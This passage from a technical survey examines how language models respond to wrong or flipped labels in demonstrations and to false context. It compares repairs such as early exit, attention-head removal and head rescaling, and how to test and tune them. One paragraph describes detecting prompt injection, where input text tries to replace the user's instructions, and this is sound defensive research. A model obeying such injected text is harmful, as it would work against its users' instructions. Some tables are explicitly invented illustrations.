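| AG News (news topics) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 73% |
| MNLI (inference) | 60.9% | 77.6% | 70% |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 34% |

A method that erased all influence of the demonstrations would lose 2.1 points on SST-2 and 0.4 on ETHOS, about as much as the losses reported for GPT-J, but it would lose 37.8 points on QQP. A small loss on tasks like SST-2 therefore can't show that the repairs to GPT-J leave useful learning intact, though they may well do so. An average over 14 datasets is more informative than SST-2 alone.

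The table also understates how much the demonstrations contribute, because its accuracies leave out replies that match no label. On AG News, 12.9% of the zero-shot replies matched none.

### Allowed answers and right answers

A model can learn from the examples which answers are allowed, such as "Positive" and "Negative" (task recognition), and which input gets which answer (task learning). An ideal repair for permuted labels would keep task recognition and discard only the wrong pairing of inputs and answers.

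Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads responsible for each. The unembedding matrix's rows for the labels in the prompt span a small subspace. If $a$ is a head's output at the last token and $P$ projects a vector onto that subspace, the head's recognition score is

$$R = \lVert P a \rVert$$

The learning score measures how strongly the head favours the correct label $y^*$ over the other $K-1$ labels, relative to $R$:

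$$T = \frac{1}{R} \cdot \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{y' \neq y^*} a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})$$

Here $w_y$ is the row for label $y$. The following table shows invented outputs for a question whose correct answer is "Positive". We assume that the rows $w_y$ for the two labels are perpendicular and have length one.

| Head | Push towards "Positive" | Push towards "Negative" | Recognition score | Learning score |
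|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| C | −1 | 2 | 2.24 | −1.34 |

Head A makes both labels more likely than unrelated words but doesn't favour either label. Head B favours the right label, and head C favours the wrong one.

Yang, Cho and Inoue scored the heads of Llama-3-8B on prompts with eight demonstrations from seven classification datasets, then removed the top 3% of each kind. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were permitted labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30% but the share of permitted labels fell by only about 10%, so the model still usually gave a permitted label, but often the wrong one.

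Induction heads resembled recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning. Removing them also had a similar effect to removing recognition heads. Yang, Cho and Inoue conclude that induction heads mainly help the model recognise the set of labels.

If so, calibrated accuracy could hide much of the harm from removing them, because it need not fall when both labels lose most of their probability to unrelated words. Early exit has the same problem. In Yang, Cho and Inoue's measurements, the correct label becomes more probable than the other labels after only a few layers, but the labels as a group don't become more probable than unrelated words until much later. A middle layer can therefore favor the correct label when the choice is limited to two labels, but produce an unrelated word when it isn't.

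### Removing the learning heads after flipped labels

The closest test of whether one can remove just the wrong pairing is in an appendix to the same study, where Yang, Cho and Inoue flipped the demonstration labels and again removed each kind of head. Removing the learning heads now raised average accuracy, while removing the recognition heads still drove it close to zero.

This looks like a repair if accuracy means agreement with the true labels, as it appears to. But with correct labels, removing the same kind of head pushed the model towards guessing, which would score 40.5% on average over the seven datasets. If the flipped labels had pushed accuracy below that level, a return to guessing would raise accuracy even though the model had recovered none of its ability to predict the true labels. Yang, Cho and Inoue plot the gain but don't state its size. If accuracy instead meant agreement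 with the flipped labels, removing the heads would have helped the model adopt the new rule, which is the opposite of a repair.

The learning heads probably carry more than the pairing of inputs with labels in the demonstrations. They attend mostly to the question, while the recognition heads attend more to the demonstration labels. The learning heads may therefore carry the model's own judgement of a film review as well as what the examples taught it, and removing them would then remove both.

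In another test, they replaced label words like "negative" with symbols like "0". Removing the recognition heads they had found with the original words then did little harm, while removing the learning heads did about as much harm as before. The loss of recognition measured with one set of labels may therefore be a poor guide to the loss with another.

### Induction heads in pattern tasks

Pattern tasks with arbitrary labels belong in the bottom left cell of the four-case table, because the model can't work out the labels without the examples. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) used such tasks in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. In one, "Foo" meant a sequence that repeats, such as "X H X H", and "Bar" meant one that doesn't, such as "Z E W F". In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" meant a piece of furniture followed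 by a profession. They replaced the outputs of the strongest induction heads with averages, and did the same to random heads from the same layers. The table shows accuracy in per cent with ten examples. Zero-shot accuracy is about 50%, the same as guessing.

| Model | Task | Full model | 1% of heads, induction | 3% of heads, induction | 3% of heads, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
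| Llama-3-8B | Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | Repetition (X H X H) | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B | Recursion (V D D D) | 88.5 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 85.1 |
| InternLM2-20B | Word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Removing about 30 of Llama's 1,024 heads, all induction heads, lowers its accuracy on the letter tasks to near chance. InternLM2 stays more accurate, but it also loses far more accuracy when induction heads are removed than when random heads are.

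A failure to recognise the set of labels can't explain these drops, because Crosbie and Shutova compared only the probabilities of the permitted words. The models lost the ability to choose between "Foo" and "Bar", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that induction heads mainly recognise the set of labels. To see what the heads were doing, Crosbie and Shutova left them in place and, on the letter tasks, blocked only their attention to labels, line breaks and colons. With 1% of the heads blocked in this way, Llama's accuracy on the repetition task fell to 65.3%, almost as low as when they removed the heads. So most of the loss came from blocking attention to the labels and the layout around them, rather than from a failure to notice the repeated letters.

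They also put arbitrary labels on ordinary language tasks. With "Foo" and "Bar" as the labels, removing 1% of Llama's heads lowered scores by around 20 points on film reviews, on hate speech and on telling subjective sentences from objective ones. When Halawi and colleagues removed a similar share of GPT-J's heads and kept the ordinary labels, the score fell by 1.26 points. The two studies used different models and different rules for choosing heads, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the loss could be many times larger when the model needs the examples.

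### Function-vector heads

A different kind of head may matter more than induction heads when the task is to recall something. A function vector is a summary of a task, such as "give the capital of this country", that certain heads write into the residual stream. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, find these heads in three steps:

1. They average a head's output over many prompts with correct examples of one task.
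2. They shuffle the answers among the examples, so that France might be paired with Tokyo.
3. They insert the average into the shuffled prompt and measure how much the right answer gains.

Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more, and the difference grew with model size. Few heads belong to both groups, but function-vector heads also tend to have high induction scores. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads.

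They attribute the earlier emphasis on induction heads partly to small models and to this overlap, but mostly to how researchers had measured in-context learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) used the difference between a model's error on the 50th token of a text and on the 500th. This difference can grow when a model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most other heads increased it, and suggest that the damage to ordinary prediction left more room for context to help. The accuracy gap has a similar weakness, as the GPT-NeoX results showed.

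Function vectors could also correct errors caused by wrong examples. In most of the models tested, adding the combined vector to prompts with shuffled answers restored most of the accuracy that correct examples give. However, the vector comes from correct examples of one task. If a user's examples defined a new rule, adding the vector for the old task would presumably push the model back towards that task.

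### Denoising heads

Copying can't explain every success, because models sometimes give a correct label that appears nowhere in their examples. In *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to attention heads that suppress irrelevant information about the question. A model could reasonably complete "Donald Trump, label:" with "President" or "Male", and examples about gender narrow the choice to "Male".

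To find these denoising heads, they trained a filter that keeps only a few directions of the residual stream and makes the model answer correctly zero-shot. They then gave the model eight examples, removed one head at a time, and measured what share of the variation between questions lay along those directions. Heads whose removal reduced this share by more than 5% counted as denoising heads. The table shows accuracy in per cent over six classification datasets. The last column shows accuracy after removing equal numbers of random heads from the same layers.

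| Model | Correct label among the examples | Full model | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | 73.4 | 56.5 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No | 14.5 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | 80.5 | 75.1 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 21.7 | 7.5 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 76.4 | 70.3 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 23.5 | 11.6 | 26.8 |

When the correct label is missing from the examples, accuracy is low, and denoising heads account for at least half of it. Liu's prompts with only "cat" labels are missing the label "dog", so a repair that damaged denoising heads might make "dog" even harder to produce. Denoising heads attend mainly to the question and are rarely induction heads, so a search for heads that attend to labels would probably select few of them.

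### Why the studies of heads disagree

Crosbie and Shutova call induction heads essential, Yin and Steinhardt find that function-vector heads matter most, and Cho and colleagues attribute nearly all in-context classification to induction and denoising heads. Each group used tasks that favor its own conclusion. To apply an arbitrary rule about letters, the model has to compare the question with the examples, whereas in many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks the answer is a fact, and the model only has to work out which kind of fact is needed.

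Denoising can't explain some of those recall tasks. Cho and colleagues' filter didn't help when the task was to name a country's capital. Every country has its own capital, so the model can't throw away the information that distinguishes one country from another. The filter did help when the task was to name a person's profession, since many people have the same one.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compared recalling facts with understanding a text, as in sentiment or hate speech classification, in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Function vectors mattered more for recalling facts. In most of the models, the most important heads for one kind of task were largely different from those for the other.

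Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies score answers. Cho and colleagues took the model's top-ranked word from its whole vocabulary as its answer, which penalises lost recognition, while Crosbie and Shutova compared only the permitted labels. Cho and colleagues also define induction heads by measuring attention from the last token to the labels, whereas Crosbie and Shutova, like Yin and Steinhardt, use repeated sequences of random tokens.

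Testing on one kind of task isn't enough to measure the harm from removing heads as a repair. The same removal could do almost no harm on capitals but severe harm on "Foo" and "Bar".

### Labels without an ordinary meaning

To check whether GPT-J was simply learning new names for the classes, Halawi and colleagues tried early exit on a version of SST-2 with the labels "A" and "B" in place of "Positive" and "Negative". If it were, the layers should have behaved the same way on both versions. When the examples had permuted labels, an early layer beat guessing on the ordinary version but not on the A/B version.

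In the A/B experiment, the model should follow the examples, because nothing in the prompt or in ordinary English makes "A" the right name for a favourable review. The examples are "incorrect" only in the sense that the researchers had the opposite naming in mind, and a model that learned the prompt's rule perfectly would score 0%. Halawi and colleagues still saw accuracy decline in the later layers. Since no early layer was above chance, the decline must have taken the final answer below chance, which means that the later layers were learning the user's rule. The same decline is a failure when the labels are "Positive" and "Negative", because the incorrect examples then contradict what the words mean.

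An early layer that scores 50% here follows neither naming. By symmetry, it should also score about 50% when the researchers count the examples as correct, unless it tends to associate "A" with good marks. Early exit at that layer would then lose what the user was trying to teach.

*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason. In Llama-2-70B, the early layers made the classes easier to tell apart, and the later layers aligned them with the label words. Uninformative labels weakened this alignment. A model may therefore have separated good reviews from bad ones by a middle layer, but not yet connected either group to "A" or "B". With familiar label words, part of that connection may already exist from training. The paper did not test early exit on permuted A/B labels, so this explanation is a guess about GPT-J.

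### Flipped labels as an error and as an instruction

Researchers who study noisy data treat a wrong label as something the model should resist. *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kang and Song, 2024) notes that real labelling produces mistakes and proposes a safeguard against them. Halawi and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced programmer who consistently uses the wrong method name. By contrast, Jerry Wei's group and Wang, Tse and Zhu treat flipped labels as a rule and ask whether the model can follow it.

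The same answers get very different marks under the two views. The table gives results in per cent after fully flipped labels.

| Model | Task | Matches the true label | Matches the flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Average of six two-class tasks | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SST-2 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | QQP | 71.6 | 28.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AG News (four topics) | 43.9 | 20.8 |

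The first row comes from Jerry Wei and colleagues, and its last figure assumes that every answer was one of the two labels. The model scores 90.3% with correct labels, so 22.5% is very poor if it should resist errors in the examples, but 77.5% is good if it should follow them as a new rule. Krishna Kumar's results for Llama on SST-2 and AG News are poor by either standard. On AG News, 35% of the answers match neither the correct label nor the flipped one, so the flipped examples must have caused some confusion.

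Krishna Kumar also reports a "semantic override rate", which is zero for all the models by definition because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and these are never the same. The last column of the table better measures whether a model follows the rule.

Wang, Tse and Zhu scored answers against the flipped labels and found that every model did better with examples than without, including models of about a billion parameters. This gain alone doesn't show that the models learned the flipped rule, so it doesn't contradict the view that small models can't learn it. Without examples, a model that can already do the task scores below chance against flipped labels. Examples that only made its answers more random would therefore raise its score towards 50%. A score well above 50% would show that the model had learned the rule.

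Instruction tuning trains a model to follow written requests. In Jerry Wei and colleagues' experiments, it made PaLM models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "Foo" and "Bar" from examples, by 9.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter version, but worse at following examples with flipped labels. When the labels were flipped, the base models' accuracy on the true labels fell as low as 31%, because they followed the examples, while the tuned models never fell below guessing. A method that stops models repeating errors could likewise preserve one of these abilities and destroy the other.

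### What a fair test has to measure

A loss in accuracy means more when one compares it with what the examples had contributed. If $A_0$ is the unmodified model's zero-shot accuracy, $A$ its accuracy after correct examples, and $A'$ its accuracy after the same examples with the repair switched on, the share of the benefit that survives is

$$\frac{A' - A_0}{A - A_0}$$

In Krishna Kumar's results, a repair that lowered the score by 1.5 points would leave 29% of the examples' benefit on SST-2 and 96% on QQP. This percentage becomes unstable when the examples hardly help, as on ETHOS, so it works best on tasks where they help a lot. Crosbie and Shutova used a similar measure and found that, on SST-2 with the usual labels, removing 1% of Llama's attention heads cut the benefit of ten examples by 113%, making the examples slightly harmful.

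A fair test of cost would need these measurements, with the same layers, heads and strengths throughout:

| Measurement | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Accuracy after correct examples, on questions that the unmodified model gets wrong zero-shot | Whether the model still learns from examples |
| Accuracy with labels such as "A" and "B", using each naming in half the prompts | Whether it can learn a rule when the names give no help |
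| Agreement with swapped labels when an instruction says that the swap is intended | Whether the repair overrides what the user asked for |
| Accuracy with one wrong example among several right ones, on a task the model cannot do zero-shot | Whether it can discount an error and keep the rest |
| Share of unrestricted answers that are permitted labels | Loss of task recognition |
| Zero-shot accuracy with the repair switched on | General damage to the model |

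Results on the questions in the first row need to be compared with those of the unmodified model after the same examples. The model had got all of these questions wrong before, so on a two-class task, random guessing would raise its accuracy on them from zero to half.

Keeping the settings fixed matters because switching the repair off for the A/B test relies on knowing that those examples deserve trust. In real use, people may not know whether the examples do.

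The swapped-label test needs an explicit instruction, such as "In this exercise, 'Positive' means that the reviewer disliked the film." Otherwise the prompt is the same as one with accidental errors, and no method can satisfy both the user who swapped the labels on purpose and the user who made mistakes. Because the instruction makes the two prompts different, a method could in principle score 100% on both. Many small models may fail to follow such an instruction even without a repair, so evaluators have to measure their unmodified score first.

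## Choosing layers, heads and strengths for a new task

Early exit needs an exit layer, ablation needs a list of heads, and steering needs a direction and a strength. The best published results use settings that researchers found for particular models and tasks. For a new task, users must first find suitable settings, usually with labelled examples, and then decide which prompts to apply the method to.

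### What each method needs

The table lists the main choices and the data researchers used to make them. Validation data means labelled questions set aside for choosing settings.

| Method | What one has to choose | Data used |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit | Exit layer | Labelled questions |
| Early exit with a tuned lens | Exit layer | Labelled questions, plus about 65 million tokens of ordinary text to train the lens |
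| DoLa | Range of layers to contrast with the last one | Two to four trial runs on validation data |
| Removing false induction heads | Number of heads | A labelled toy dataset |
| Removing susceptible heads | Number of heads | Prompts with known answers, with and without an error |
| PH3 | Number of heads | 200 examples to find the heads, plus validation data |
| JuICE | Two strengths | 4 examples to find the heads, plus validation data |
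| Inference-time intervention | Number of heads and strength | 5,918 true and false answers |

The figure for the tuned lens comes from the training schedule of Belrose and colleagues, which had 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

JuICE seems to need the fewest labels. It uses four examples to search for heads, though in Gemma-2b a single example was enough to find good ones. Li and colleagues also used validation data to choose the two strengths from 24 combinations. PH3 is less dependable with so little data. When Li and colleagues gave it four examples instead of 200, its accuracy after false paragraphs fell from 42.4% to 0.1% in Gemma-2b, though it held steady in Llama-3-8B.

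Choosing between two similar layers can take hundreds of labelled questions. Suppose one layer is truly 5 points more accurate than another, and on a fifth of the questions only one of them is right. With 100 labelled questions, the measured difference has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the worse layer scores higher about one time in eight. With 500 questions, this happens less than 1% of the time.

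The test prompts also need to contain the kinds of errors found in real prompts. Permuting the labels of correct examples is an easy way to make test prompts, but a setting that works on those may do little for real mistakes. When Halawi and colleagues removed five heads from GPT-J, for instance, it helped much less with half-correct labels than with permuted ones.

### Why the choice needs separate data

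If researchers try many settings and report the best score, part of that score is luck. Suppose 30 layers are all exactly as accurate as the last one, and each measured accuracy has an independent random error of about 1.6 points, which is typical for 1,000 questions. On average, the best of the 30 will seem about 3 points better than the last layer. With 100 questions, it will seem about 10 points better. Neighbouring layers make similar predictions, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. Choosing the setting on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another avoids this problem.

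The best layer can differ even between samples of the same task. Chuang and colleagues tested a simpler version of DoLa, which always contrasts the last layer with the same early layer, on two random samples of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. With LLaMA-7B, layer 10 was best on the first sample and layer 2 on the second, where using layer 10 hurt performance. Standard DoLa chooses the early layer for each token from within a range, so one compares only two to four ranges instead of 16 to 40 layers and is less likely to pick a setting that did well by luck.

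Choosing heads presents the same problem. Sakai and colleagues tried choosing LLaMA-7B's contrast layer with one attention head per layer instead of the average of all heads. Head 6 scored 38.4% on TruthfulQA's MC3 measure, compared with 36.8% for the average. They also tested all 32 heads on five random subsets of 100 questions, and head 6 came first in three. This suggests a real advantage, but the subsets came from the same benchmark, so they can't show whether head 6 would help elsewhere. Heads are also numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no obvious reason why head 6 should be special in several layers.

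Jiao and colleagues highlight improvements of over 10% from removing heads after one wrong demonstration, but the average gain across all 24 combinations of model, kind of head and number of heads was 3.9%. Someone who has to choose the number of heads in advance should expect a gain closer to the average.

### Exit layers across models, datasets and prompts

Halawi and colleagues list an exit layer for each model and count the datasets on which exiting there beat the full model when the prompt's labels were permuted. The table shows their eight base models. The 16 datasets include two variants made for the study, the toy Unnatural task and the film reviews with "A" and "B" as labels.

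| Model | Layers in the model | Exit after layer | Datasets improved, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 48 | 36 | 13 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 13 | 12 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 28 | 16 | 15 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 5 | 11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 19 | 16 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 44 | 27 | 14 |

The three instruction-tuned models improved on 11 to 13 of the 16 datasets. If early exit had no effect and each dataset were equally likely to improve or worsen, a model would still improve on at least 11 about 10% of the time. A count of 11 is therefore weak evidence by itself, especially since Halawi and colleagues describe no separate data for choosing the layers. The counts for GPT-J and Llama-2-7B are far too high to be due to chance.

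No simple rule predicts the exit layer. The four Pythia models have similar designs and training data, but their exit layers range from 16% to 58% of the way through the model, with no steady trend by size. The critical layer, where accuracy after correct demonstrations diverges from accuracy after incorrect ones, doesn't predict the exit layer either. Pythia-6.9B's exit layer is four layers before its critical layer, while GPT-J's is two or three layers after.

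The choice of layer can also change the conclusion about a model. Halawi and colleagues report that cutting GPT-NeoX after layer 32 barely improved its average results. When cut after layer 27, it did better than the full model on 14 of the 16 datasets. This count doesn't show how large the improvements were, but a poor choice of layer may partly explain the weak average.

The wording of the prompt matters even when the model and dataset are fixed. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 prompt formats for SST-2's film reviews, apparently with GPT-J. After incorrect demonstrations, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers in ten formats. Four formats showed no such pattern, and one gave poor accuracy even with correct demonstrations. Someone who tuned an exit layer on one format would therefore need to check it again after rewording the prompt.

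### Heads on new tasks

Heads seem to carry over between tasks better than exit layers carry over between models. Removing the five GPT-J heads that Halawi and colleagues chose on the toy task helped on average across 14 other datasets. The average loss of accuracy after correct labels was small, but it varied between datasets, so a new dataset could lose more. On Ethos, the hate speech dataset, removing the heads narrowed the gap between correct and permuted labels by 29% but lowered accuracy after correct labels by 6 points.

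Jiao and colleagues compared the heads they found on their two tasks, Operator Induction and learning invented words. In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the 20 most susceptible heads were the same for both tasks, but only 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads were. Both overlaps are well above chance, because the model has more than 1,000 heads and two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average.

They then removed the ten heads found to be most susceptible on the invented-word task and tested the models on Operator Induction. Performance with one wrong demonstration rose by 3.8% on average. Removing ten heads chosen on Operator Induction itself had raised it by 3.2%, so choosing the heads on another task did not measurably reduce the gain, which was small in both cases.

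JuICE offers the strongest evidence of transfer, though it concerns false statements rather than false demonstrations. Li and colleagues chose the heads for both JuICE and PH3 using only facts about capital cities, then tested them on five other kinds of fact. The table shows percentage accuracy after a false paragraph, and the last column gives the unmodified model's accuracy without any false claim.

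| Model | Kind of fact | PH3 | JuICE | No false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | Capitals | 88.1 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| Gemma-2b | Official languages | 82.7 | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2b | Average of the other four | 20.9 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Capitals | 92.4 | 97.3 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Official languages | 84.0 | 95.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Average of the other four | 14.8 | 78.8 | 70.3 |

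PH3 and JuICE perform similarly on capitals and, to a lesser extent, on languages, which are also facts about countries. On athletes, authors and companies, PH3 loses most of its effect, while JuICE restores accuracy to roughly its level without the false claim. Testing only on capitals would have missed most of this difference. In OLMo-7B, however, PH3 did slightly better after single false sentences, averaging 78.4% to JuICE's 77.5%.

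### Contrast ranges on new tasks

The best range of layers for DoLa depends on the benchmark. Chuang and colleagues got their best validation results for all four LLaMA models from the highest range on TruthfulQA and the lowest on FACTOR. They suggest this is due to answer length. TruthfulQA's answers are short and depend on a few key facts, for which the model's predictions change in late layers. FACTOR's answers are long sentences full of ordinary words, for which contrasting with a lower layer works better. The lowest range also worked best on GSM8K, where answers include written reasoning.

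Sakai and colleagues repeated the selection for ten models and found this pattern in only five, the four LLaMA models and Phi-2. Four others used the same range for both benchmarks, and LLaMA-3.1-8B used the lower half for TruthfulQA and the upper half for FACTOR. A range chosen for one model is therefore only a first guess for another.

### Recognising a misleading prompt

Even well-chosen settings may do harm when the demonstrations are correct, so it would help to apply them only to misleading prompts. One possible sign of a misleading prompt is how the model's predictions change from layer to layer. The table shows invented probabilities of "Positive" for a favourable review, rescaled so that "Positive" and "Negative" add up to one.

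| Demonstrations | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 22 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Permuted labels | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The lead of "Positive" grows across the layers when the labels in the prompt are correct, but grows and then disappears when they are permuted. A simple detector could flag cases where a middle layer and the last layer favour different labels. A more flexible one could learn how the lead normally changes across layers and flag unusual patterns.

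Belrose and colleagues used paths from the tuned lens to detect prompt injection, where text in the input tries to replace the user's instructions, and report that accuracy was often near-perfect. Permuted labels may be harder to detect, because an injected command often calls for an answer unrelated to the task, whereas a false "Negative" is a normal answer to a sentiment question. Middle layers that lean towards one label would also cause false alarms unless the detector corrected for the lean.

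Other researchers have looked for signs that a passage contradicts what the model learned in training. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) reports that a linear probe detected such conflicts more accurately in the middle layers than in later ones. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) found no sign of conflict in the early layers. It also found that in Llama-3-8B, the values in the residual stream from layers 20 to 30 had a more skewed distribution when the model answered from the passage rather than from memory.

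If a probe detects the signal in a middle layer, the model can stop there and give its answer. If the signal appears only in layers 20 to 30, some heads may already have copied the error, and correcting them would require a second run.

A passage that conflicts with what the model learned in training may also be correct, since what the model learned may be out of date. In Operator Induction, however, an example can be wrong without conflicting with anything the model learned in training.

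Uncertainty is a weaker signal that a prompt contains an error. When Jiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B one wrong demonstration, the average entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, rose by a little less than one standard deviation. If that standard deviation describes normal variation between questions, a threshold halfway between the averages with and without the error would catch about 68% of prompts with an error but also flag about 33% of clean ones.

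### How false alarms and misses change accuracy

Whether a detector is worth using depends on how common misleading prompts are. Let $q$ be their share, $h$ the share of them that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of good prompts that it flags by mistake. If the repair gains $G$ points on a misleading prompt and costs $C$ points on a good one, average accuracy changes by

$$q\,h\,G - (1-q)\,f\,C$$

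For GPT-J, early exit gained 10.30 points after permuted labels and lost 1.54 after correct ones. The table uses these figures to compare two detectors with exiting early on every prompt. The second detector's error rates are estimates from Qwen3-4B's entropy, used here only as an illustration.

| Share of prompts with permuted labels | Early exit on every prompt | Catches 80%, flags 10% of good prompts | Catches 68%, flags 33% of good prompts |
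|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.95 | +0.27 | −0.13 |
| 20% | +0.83 | +1.52 | +0.99 |
| 50% | +4.38 | +4.04 | +3.25 |

When only 5% of prompts are misleading, the better detector turns a loss into a small gain, while the weaker one still does slightly more harm than good. When half are misleading, it is better to exit early on every prompt, because the misses cost more than the false alarms. Without a detector, early exit pays off once more than 13% of prompts have permuted labels, since

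$$\frac{C}{G+C} = \frac{1.54}{11.84} \approx 0.13$$

These figures probably understate the harm from false alarms, because they assume that false alarms fall on typical good prompts. A detector that looks for late changes in the answer will often flag prompts whose examples correctly overrule the model's first guess, which is where a repair does the most damage. If the repair lowered accuracy on wrongly flagged prompts by 20 points, using the better detector would lower average accuracy by about 1.5 points when 5% of prompts are misleading. To break even, the detector could flag no more than about 2% of good prompts.

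### Reasoning models and larger models

The number of examples also affects whether a repair is needed. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) tested worked solutions with either false answers or false reasoning. With four or five examples, accuracy was about the same as with correct ones. With 40, false reasoning halved accuracy on GSM8K and on a task about dates. A repair tuned on 40 examples could therefore have drawbacks and no benefit in a prompt with five. The model's token probabilities also fluctuated more after false examples than after correct ones, which might be another warning sign.

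Even good examples can worsen the performance of models that reason at length. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested five reasoning models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on problems in competition mathematics and science. The models did worse with relevant worked solutions as examples than with no examples. A detector that looked only for errors in the examples would miss this problem.

Long reasoning also raises the question of when to intervene within an answer. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) trained a probe to check every token for conflicts between an image, the text and the model's knowledge. Such conflicts affect very few tokens, so the training gave those tokens extra weight because the probe could otherwise have scored well by never reporting a conflict. A reliable detector of this kind would let a repair act on only a few tokens.

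The largest model on which a repair method is known to have been tested directly with wrong demonstrations is GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on a model with 65 billion, but on factual and reasoning questions without planted errors. Reasoning models have been tested only at much smaller sizes. The largest from which Jiao and colleagues removed heads was Qwen3-4B in thinking mode.

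## Warnings, better examples and further training

Someone who suspects that the examples in a prompt are wrong can delete them. In Krishna Kumar's tests, deleting the permuted examples would have raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on film reviews by 43 points, a much larger gain than GPT-J got from early exit. On QQP question pairs, it would have lowered accuracy by 31 points, because even mislabelled examples helped with that task. Other remedies still make some use of the examples without changing the model's activations, or retrain the model.

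| Remedy | What one needs access to | What one has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting all the examples | The prompt | That they do more harm than good |
| Warning the model | The prompt | Nothing, but the model must be able to spot the errors |
| Adding a correct example at the end | The prompt | One answer that is certainly right |
| Calibration | The probabilities of the labels | The list of permitted labels |
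| Filtering | The prompt and a model that gives probabilities | Nothing, if that model judges the examples well |
| Relabelling | The prompt and a second model to train | The right labels for a sample of examples |
| Training | The model's weights, or a training service | Usually the right answers to the training questions |

Users of closed models can change the prompt and check their examples with a separate open model. They can use calibration and in-context contrastive decoding only if the provider returns label probabilities.

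### Telling the model to use its own knowledge

Li and colleagues compared JuICE, their method of rescaling attention heads, with instructing the model to answer only from memory. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over six kinds of fact.

| Model | False sentence | With the instruction | False paragraph | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 11.3 | 29.6 | 0.2 | 10.5 |
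| Llama-2-7B | 25.9 | 55.0 | 0.2 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.0 | 70.1 | 0.4 | 3.7 |

After a single false sentence, the instruction restores most of the accuracy Llama-3-8B loses from its 78.7% without a false claim. After a coherent false paragraph, the instruction has almost no effect, while JuICE reaches 84.7%. The effect also depends on the kind of fact. For company founders, the instruction lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy after a false sentence from 29.3% to 16.6%. For authors, it raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 2.2% to 77.7%. This is well above the 55.6% the model scores on the plain questions, so the instruction probably also changed how the model begins its answers.

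All of these are base models, not trained to follow instructions. But instruction tuning doesn't seem to be enough. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) gave six instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions with a document that argued for a wrong option. They counted how often a model chose that option on questions it had answered correctly without the document. Then they added a system prompt telling the model to use its own knowledge if the document seemed to contain errors.

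On Natural Questions, the warning reduced this rate by 69.1 for GPT-4o and 20.1 for GPT-4o mini, but hardly at all for four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Han and colleagues call these figures percentage points in one place and percentage changes in another, so the exact size of the reductions is unclear, but the difference between the models is large either way. The researchers suggest that the closed models benefited more because they follow system prompts more strictly. Another possible reason is that the open models knew less. They answered only 60% to 64% of the questions correctly without the document, and some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, which give a model no basis for rejecting the document.

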